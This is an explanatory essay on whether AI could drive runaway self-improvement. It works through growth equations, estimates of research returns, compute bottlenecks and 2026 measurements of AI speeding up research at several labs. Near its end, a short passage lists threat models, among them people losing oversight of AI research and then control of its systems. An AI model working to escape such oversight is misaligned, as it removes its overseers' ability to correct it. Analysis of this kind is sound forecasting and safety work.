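In 2022, superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, while AI experts' was 3 per cent. Superforecasters aren't an obvious replacement for AI researchers, because they earned their reputation on questions that were settled within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. AI researchers' views are most useful on the parts of the self-improvement loop they work on every day, such as whether a model can distinguish a promising experiment from a useless one.

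## When self-improvement would run away and when it would fade

Better AI can do more research, but each discovery may make the next one harder to find. Whether AI-run research speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger. School algebra is enough to find the tipping point, but measuring how close today's AI is to it is much harder. Estimates based on nearly the same equations range from a tenth to rather more than half of the strength the self-improvement loop would need to sustain itself.

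### Growth as a power of capability

Let A be the capability of an AI system on some scale. The simplest models make its rate of improvement proportional to a power of A:

rate of improvement = k × A^q

The constant k sets the starting pace, and q sets how strongly capability feeds back into progress. If q is 0, A grows by the same amount every year, however good the system already is. If q is 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. Between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get larger but don't keep up with A, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. A system that starts out improving at 10 per cent a year would need this many years:

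| Improvement over the start | q = ½ | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 5 |
| 4 times | 20 | 13.9 | 7.5 |
| 16 times | 60 | 27.7 | 9.4 |
| 1,024 times | 620 | 69.3 | 9.99 |
| Infinity | never | never | 10 |

Progress can fade without stopping. With q at ½, the system still becomes a thousand times better, but it takes 620 years instead of 69. The loop could be even weaker. In early 2018, a computer scientist writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy considered a rate of improvement that follows the logarithm of intelligence, which makes growth barely faster than linear. He found it very plausible that machine design would have diminishing returns like those in computer chess.

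### From researchers to a threshold

To find q for AI research, one has to know how progress depends on the people or machines doing the work. Recent models mostly start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A now stands for the efficiency of AI software, or how much useful work it gets from a given amount of compute. L is research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.4 times as fast (2^0.5). The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, a constant number of researchers could keep efficiency growing exponentially. The larger β is, the faster the number of researchers has to grow to maintain the same rate of growth in efficiency.

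Once AI does all the research, Ord explains, labour is the compute that runs the machine researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency, so L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of improvement = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If compute stays fixed, everything in front of the last A is constant, so the equation is again k × A^q, with q = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the same loop, also with compute fixed and labour proportional to the level of software.

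Ord uses r for the exponent, 1 + λ − β, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, the returns to research effort. Both are greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether progress accelerates, but the same ratio can correspond to very different rates of acceleration. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.3, and efficiency has to double 11 times before progress is ten times as fast. If λ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the ratio is still 2, but the exponent is 1.1 and the same speed-up takes 33 doublings.

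The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, when both grow steadily. A high ratio leads to runaway improvement only if the product itself adds to the research labour. For chips, the ratio was about 5 between 1971 and 2014, but improvement didn't run away because better chips did not supply the extra engineers.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

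The power formula reaches infinity at a finite date whenever its exponent is above 1. Ord calls this singular growth, and his main result is that it is much harder to achieve than the formula implies. The formula treats improvement as continuous, but a feedback loop works in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl builds in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound has to cross the room each time. In AI, one turn of the loop can take months, a length Ord calls the generation time.

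Solomonoff's toy model, in which the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, reaches infinity at year 4 only because the later doublings take minutes, then seconds, then less. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months, about as long as a large training run takes today. The first four doublings still end at year 3.75, with a 16-fold gain. The fifth also takes three months, so the gain at year 4 is 32-fold instead of infinite. At year 5 it is 512-fold, and after that it grows 16-fold every year, which is fast but only exponential.

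Singular growth therefore needs generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Suppose the nth generation takes 12/n months, so the first four take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months. The total in years is 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, the sum that Yampolskiy used against Walsh to show that shrinking gains can add up without limit. Here the terms are waiting times, so the unlimited total rules out a singularity, because only a finite number of generations can finish by any given date.

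The size of each gain matters surprisingly little to whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. A system that squares its score once a year, starting from 2, passes 4 billion after five years but never reaches infinity. A system that adds only one point per turn reaches it if each turn takes half as long as the last. Ord concludes that we should by default expect growth that is faster than exponential but not singular.

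He thinks an explosion could go through several phases. Growth would speed up as machines took over the research and shortened the loop. When the loop could not get any shorter, growth might settle into a new exponential, much steeper than the old one, and then flatten out as the system approached a ceiling. The limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data might set that ceiling well below any limit on intelligence itself.

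This result doesn't make self-improvement safe. In the example with turns of 12/n months, 82 turns finish within five years, and if each one doubles efficiency, the total gain is more than a trillion trillion. Ord also points out that if automation merely sped everything up tenfold, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. Monthly growth of 10, then 20, then 30 per cent never leads to a singularity if the pattern continues, though it would look like the start of one. Growth rates alone can therefore mislead, and Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times.

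### What the estimates of r are worth

Chan and colleagues base their case on 2025 work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill estimated the ratio λ/β from historical data on three subfields of AI. Their estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third lies wholly above 1.

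Averaged over the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. The ratio and Ord's exponent are both about 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1. Chan and colleagues combine these values with an estimate that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's progress at today's rate takes about five weeks. Two months later, the same formula gives infinity. The tenfold speed-up therefore comes close to the point where the formula has to fail, and Chan and colleagues themselves note that some problems must be solved in sequence and that hardware speed is limited.

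The value of λ is also suspicious. Jones's exponent is supposed to be at most 1, since extra researchers duplicate some of each other's work, but a λ of 1.40 implies that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. The most likely explanation is that compute was growing at the same time, which Chan and colleagues accept would make the estimates of r too high. The speed of the acceleration is less sensitive to this problem. If λ is 1 and the ratio stays at 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

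Other weaknesses could push the estimates either way. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a field, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields. They also measured the efficiency of training a model, but the number of machine researchers depends most directly on the efficiency of running a model. On the other hand, such estimates mostly leave out improvements made after the main training run. They may also undervalue capability, since many mediocre researchers may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would. Economists have tested these equations on growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether they hold at a hundred times that rate.

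### Compute, data, stubborn tasks and time

Diminishing returns are the only friction that r measures. The others could stop an explosion even if r were well above 1.

Compute may be the most serious constraint, because machine researchers would have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how well research labour can replace compute. Their two models gave conflicting answers. In the basic model, labour can replace compute. The other model assumes that useful experiments have to grow along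 with the largest training runs, so a shortage of compute prevents an explosion. More efficient software then doesn't help, because it enlarges the training runs as fast as it reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size.

The evidence on that assumption is mixed. Researchers already predict the performance of large models from very small ones, and better methods might extend this. But some improvements only help at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that training methods have improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. In their extreme example, capability is training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and A, the level of the algorithms. If T is 10, raising A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more. If real algorithms are anything like this, a company that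 automated its research without buying more chips would soon stop making gains, even though past progress had been excellent.

Data is a constraint mainly outside the digital world. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028, according to Chan and colleagues. Models can make up for this by learning from their own attempts where a computer can check the results, as in mathematics, programming and much of AI research. They can do this far less in biology. An explosion could therefore also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues think the near-term danger is more likely to be an acceleration in narrow, checkable skills than in everything at once.

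Tasks that AI can't do might stop the loop partway. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. The part that AI doesn't improve sets the limit, as with a chip-design tool that does half of the job. If two training steps use equal resources and AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, overall efficiency doesn't quite double. Some improvements also have a low ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. The economist Anton Korinek and colleagues have found that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in theory overcome such bottlenecks, but there is no data on which tasks will resist automation longest.

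Long training runs limit how short the generation time can be, as in the three-month example. Companies can partly avoid this limit by improving a finished model several times instead of training a new one, or by training more efficiently so that a given level of ability takes less time to reach. Chan and colleagues admit they have no direct evidence on how much either method can help. By Ord's reasoning, a model that only rewrites its own tools and instructions could complete a round of self-improvement in seconds, but would probably run out of improvements quickly.

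### Measuring the loop as it is now

Estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead examine the present loop for "self-sustaining acceleration", which they define as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. They multiply three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is greater than 1.

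The calculation is easier to follow in doublings:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been roughly tripling each year, so one doubling of effort has bought about one doubling of efficiency.
2. One doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort. That comes to roughly 15 per cent more effort per point.

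There is almost no direct evidence on how much a point adds. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Over 16 points, the threshold requires research effort to rise about 12-fold. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9 per cent per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. A fourfold rise is two doublings and a 12-fold rise is about 3.6, so on the survey figure the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

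Naam thinks the loop is weaker. He linked his chart of its strength to the same model, and wrote that it would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". One adjustment is enough to close the gap between his estimate and the 9 per cent figure. The fourfold gain is in people's own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues note that total research effort rises by less, because it also depends on compute. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour also counts for a third of research effort, making people four times as productive multiplies that effort by only the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. The loop is then about five times too weak. If people are only twice as productive, it is about eleven times too weak.

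The inputs are so uncertain that neither verdict is very reliable. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort only tripled, each doubling of effort would produce about two doublings of efficiency. The threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, and the 9 per cent figure would exceed it. If labour made up a third of research effort, however, the loop would still be less than half as strong as it needs to be. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors called their calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

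The 9 per cent figure is also an average over more than a year, and recent points are probably worth more than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to rise as models improve, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

### Where Naam and Chan and colleagues part

Chan and colleagues agree that the loop has not reached the threshold, but they cite Cunningham's paper to say that newer systems are probably approaching it. They and Naam therefore use the same model but make different assumptions about the parts nobody has measured.

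The biggest difference is over automation. The condition that r must exceed 1 assumes that AI does all the research, so that doubling software efficiency doubles the research workforce. In the current loop, with the adjustment for labour's share, doubling efficiency raises research effort by roughly 7 to 14 per cent. Naam's estimate is about a loop in which people still do much of the work, so it is good evidence that no runaway has started. It is much weaker evidence about full automation, because the loop could strengthen abruptly when the last human bottlenecks go. Chan and colleagues' r applies only to full automation, which no one has yet observed.

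Even if AI research were fully automated, there would still be disagreement about how much compute limits progress. Chan and colleagues leave compute out of their calculation for simplicity, while Naam stresses that AI companies have needed exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace of progress. Suppose machines did all the research, but labour still counted for only a third of research effort and the supply of experiments stayed fixed. Doubling the number of machine researchers would then raise effort by only 26 per cent, and each doubling of effort would have to produce three doublings of efficiency for self-improvement to sustain itself. None of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates is that high. The objection is much weaker if experiments can stay small while models grow, because better software then lets the same compute run more of them. Whitfill and Wu's two models differ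 on whether experiments can stay small.

By comparison, the choice of r matters little. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, and Chan and colleagues' average is 1.39. Using the highest central estimate, 1.9, instead of 1 would less than double the strength of the loop, while the assumptions about automation and compute can each change it severalfold.

Naam and Chan and colleagues also have different events in mind. Naam doubts that there will be a "sudden explosion to incomprehensible superintelligence" soon, but he expects incredibly rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. Chan and colleagues mean only years of progress within months, which a loop too weak to sustain itself could still deliver for a while. Suppose full automation made research ten times faster overnight, after which each doubling of efficiency slowed research by a tenth. If a doubling took 4.5 months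 before automation, the next seven would take about four and a half months in total, instead of more than two and a half years. Chan and colleagues write that an explosion in their sense requires self-sustaining acceleration, but a one-off jump of this size would give governments hardly more time to react.

AI companies could settle much of this with data they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models. The best test of the compute bottleneck would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress, though that would be expensive. It would be much cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

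## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI already does much of the work of building AI, and at Anthropic it has probably made AI improve faster. Nobody has yet shown that this acceleration leads to further acceleration. Most of the evidence comes from 2026, when companies began to publish figures about their own research. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, how much faster it makes the staff, and how much faster AI models improve, and the three can differ widely. In mid-2026, Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024. By one estimate, this made researchers about 2.5 times as productive, which would make research as a whole perhaps 1.7 times as fast.

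### How much of the work AI does

The best-known figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent, in February 2025. Other companies are less specific. Chan and colleagues cite OpenAI as saying that it uses AI assistance "in practically all parts of the company", and Google as saying that it does so in almost all work that involves writing code.

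The share of code written by AI doesn't measure how hard the code was to write, how long people spent checking it, or whether it was worth writing. It also leaves out work other than coding, such as choosing an experiment or working out why it failed, so a company where AI writes all the code could still depend on its staff for every decision.

Anthropic's later measure, published in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, covers research as well as code. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, chat messages and documents for July, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff did each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By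 August, Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a high-level request while a person only supervised. The figure was 1 per cent in March, according to Chan and colleagues. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but none was fully autonomous.

That is a steep rise for five months, although the ratings came from Anthropic's own model. The effect on speed could still be small. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and helped with nothing else, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger gain has to come from the tasks that people and AI do together.

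Claude does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In another trial, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time and cost about 18,000 dollars. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

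There is less evidence about judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a mistake, and asked several models what they would have done next. Mythos Preview's suggestion beat the researcher's 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for the best model of November 2025. Picking the researchers' mistakes put them at a disadvantage, and another Claude model judged the suggestions, so the improvement between models is more informative than the 64 per cent figure. Anthropic says that Claude is still well behind people at choosing goals.

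An outside test produced less impressive results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on any task. On the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Two Claude models, however, reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch AI studies AI companies but doesn't train frontier models, so the result may not carry over to Anthropic's engineers. The result still suggests that AI can take over a large share of research tasks before it can do a researcher's job.

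### How much faster researchers become

Anthropic says that its eightfold rise in code per engineer "is almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, estimated the true gain (Kwa 2026), though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. He assumed that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, eight times as much code then raises the researcher's total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times. The gain is smaller than eightfold because extra code adds less and less value when the amount of thinking stays the same. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5 times, because AI probably helps least with the code that matters most.

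Even that could be too high if AI writes wordier code. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate was very rough. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, researchers are only about twice as productive. They also write code they would never have bothered with before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that an engineer thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent four years on them.

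Staff usually report larger gains than Kwa's. The estimates below come from different groups and from different generations of AI:

| Evidence | Date | Output compared with working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR's randomised trial with open-source developers | Early 2025 | About 0.8 times |
| Ryan Greenblatt's estimate for AI researchers | Spring 2026 | 1.6 times |
| Median of 130 Anthropic research staff | March 2026 | 4 times |
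| Kwa's estimate for Anthropic researchers | Mid-2026 | 2.5 times |
| Informal reports by Anthropic staff | Autumn 2026 | About 12 times |

The METR trial is the best reason to distrust self-reports. METR randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for. The developers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. Kwa thinks the slowdown was partly due to inexperience with the tools, and the AI of early 2025 was much weaker than today's, so we can't infer much from the trial about how much AI helps now. But it shows that people can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. METR can't easily repeat the trial because many developers now refuse to work without AI.

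METR reviewed an Anthropic survey from February 2026 and concluded that it was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR, which runs its own survey of AI users, warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Benjamin Todd cites his estimate of 1.6 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and calculates that it would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because research also depends on compute. Kwa uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55. Under this formula, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make research about 1.7 times as fast, and they would have to be 3.5 times as productive to double its pace.

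### How much faster AI itself improves

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the length of software task that a model can complete about half the time, where length means how long the task takes a human expert. From 2019 to 2025 this length doubled roughly every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about METR's 2026 update, puts the recent pace at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

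The faster trend began around 2024, when AI still wrote very little of the code at AI companies, so self-improvement is very unlikely to have started it. Epoch AI found that faster progress on several measures coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies were also using more reinforcement learning and giving models more compute for each answer. Another measure, which allowed models only five attempts at a task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

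Task length has also become a poor guide to whether progress is still speeding up. By Anthropic's figures, Claude models could do four-minute tasks in March 2024, 90-minute tasks a year later and 12-hour tasks a year after that. Growth was about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, but the apparent slowdown may not be real, because the 12-hour figure is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which is wide because METR has few tasks that long. Growth in the second year could therefore have been anywhere from 3.5-fold to 44-fold. METR was still having trouble with measurement in November 2026, according to the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

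The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

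METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of METR's evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

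METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7, close to what Kwa's estimate implies. Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure, because Anthropic removed evidence from the published report, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR had access that no other outside group has had, and it could disclose whether its findings depended on the removed material. Its judgement therefore deserves more weight than a company's announcement, but less than a result that others can reproduce.

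Another weakness is the index itself, because progress on such an index can differ a good deal from progress at useful work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, but Fable scored 17 points higher on Epoch's hand-graded test of real work. According to its *Notes*, METR found earlier in 2026 that about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a popular benchmark's tests were not good enough for the software's maintainers to accept.

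Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about twice the old rate of progress if AI is the plausible cause, which is the main reason it matters whether the pace has exactly doubled. In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early-warning threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values on both sides of 2, so it can't show whether the pace has doubled.

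If the pace really has doubled, researchers must have become much more than twice as fast, according to Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment. A model's ability depends on its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup in algorithms. Cotra estimates that the current figure is about ten, because discoveries also get harder to find as a company works through the easy ones faster.

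This roughly agrees with the twelvefold gain reported by Anthropic's staff but is well above Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for a few months earlier. Researchers may have sped up a great deal between July and October, or Kwa may have underestimated the gain by counting only AI's help with code. The index may also exaggerate the acceleration, or something other than AI may have caused some of it.

### OpenAI's record and Google DeepMind's

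OpenAI published a different kind of measurement on 22 November. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It uses log-perplexity, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the piece of text that actually comes next. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct next piece rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then 47 per cent.

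*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record of log-perplexity, which fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Each further reduction normally takes much more compute than the last, so a slowdown would have been less surprising.

The "seven times" figure compares 2026 with a period when OpenAI was making most of its progress outside pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The company's models improved mainly through later training, such as learning to reason. If OpenAI had turned back to pretraining, the curve would bend sharply even if AI had done none of the research. The test data are also limited and come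 only from OpenAI's own code. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

Something in OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but the record doesn't identify the cause. Pachocki wrote that fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in an "avalanche" as soon as 2027, as they had in mathematics. This suggests he doesn't think AI has produced one in pretraining yet.

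If AI speeds up research, the effect might also appear in public records of discoveries. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined such records for cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. Discoveries are a useful check on benchmarks because a company can't produce them just by training a model on similar questions. But only the algorithms bear directly on self-improvement, since AI that proves many theorems is not necessarily good at building AI. Public records also miss the discoveries that AI companies keep private, which probably matter most to self-improvement.

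The strongest contrary evidence comes from Google DeepMind, which found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026, according to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

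Less than two months later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, appeared to disagree. In an interview reported by The News International (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains. Both statements could be true if discoveries are getting harder to find and AI is doing more and more of the work just to keep progress steady. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to support his remark, so the October report deserves more weight.

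Google DeepMind's result shows that a company can hand most of its coding to AI without any visible change in the pace of progress, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to how close AI is to a runaway. The result doesn't refute METR's, since the two companies may use AI differently.

### Whether compute and spending explain it

AI companies have been spending more every year, so their models would have improved quickly even without AI's help. Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 each year. If compute grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, that growth helps explain why progress continued, but not why it sped up.

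Training compute seems a poor explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, similarly wrote on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms account for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

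This weakens an explanation Todd favoured in the spring. On Anthropic's index, Mythos Preview made about six months' progress in two months, and its price suggested that it was about five times as large as its predecessor. Todd thought Anthropic might have made a single large jump in compute that it could not repeat. Such guesses look less reliable if outsiders have usually overestimated Anthropic's training runs. However, Kaplan's account comes from an interested party, since it supports Anthropic's preference for limits based on what models can do.

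Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company that gives its researchers more chips for experiments can find better algorithms sooner, even if its training runs stay the same size and AI does none of the research. So Kaplan's evidence counts against larger training runs as the cause of the faster pace, but not against more compute for experiments. Anthropic also dropped a plan for METR to check how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. Moving chips from safety to capabilities could raise the pace without any increase in total compute.

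Revenue could speed up AI development too. Companies can spend what they earn from useful AI on more chips and staff to build better AI. This is also a feedback loop, but it is slower and depends on customers, investors and chip factories. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

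METR thinks that causes other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI is the main reason it has continued. This is plausible, since Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research in March 2026 but a quarter of it by August. But experiments, revenue and staff were also growing while AI spread through the company, so timing alone can't separate their effects.

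### What would show that the loop feeds itself

METR found that progress went at one speed, then at about twice that speed. AI could cause this by giving researchers a single large boost, after which the pace stays constant or slowly falls. If each advance in AI speeds up the next, the pace keeps increasing.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the slope is already steepening. He accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, but thinks including Anthropic's unreleased models rules this out, because it raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Both numbers are well inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so the difference could easily be noise. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that is a forecast, based partly on evidence that Anthropic removed.

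The clearest proof would be equal gains in ability that take less and less time while compute and human labour stay constant. Suppose a company's models used to gain ten points on a reliable index every twelve months, and now gain them every six. If the next ten points also take six months, AI is helping, but the process isn't accelerating. If they take five months and the ten after that take four, with the same chips and number of staff, each improvement is speeding up the next. Fully automated research should follow this pattern if r exceeds 1 and no other bottleneck intervenes.

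No company will hold its chips and staff constant for the experiment, so researchers would have to estimate how much of each gain came from added chips and staff and subtract it. They would also need harder tests, because models are close to the maximum score on Anthropic's current benchmarks, and a model's progress appears to slow near that maximum even if it is still improving. Anthropic also decided in November to delay its next training run, and the resulting gap in the record could be mistaken for slowing progress.

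A company could learn more by varying the AI instead. It could give randomly chosen teams its newest model while the others kept the previous one, then compare how much each group improved the company's algorithms with the same compute. One trial would measure how much a better model helps. Repeating it with each new model would show whether the gains are large enough, and growing fast enough, to outpace the rising difficulty of research.

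## Whether a runaway would be dangerous

AlphaGo Zero mastered Go within days without harming anyone, so anyone concerned about a runaway has to explain how fast progress would lead to harm. Chan and colleagues describe three ways it could: the dangers of AI could grow faster than society's defences, people could lose oversight of AI research and then control of the systems it produces, and whoever has the best AI could escape the usual checks on power.

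### Defences, oversight and power

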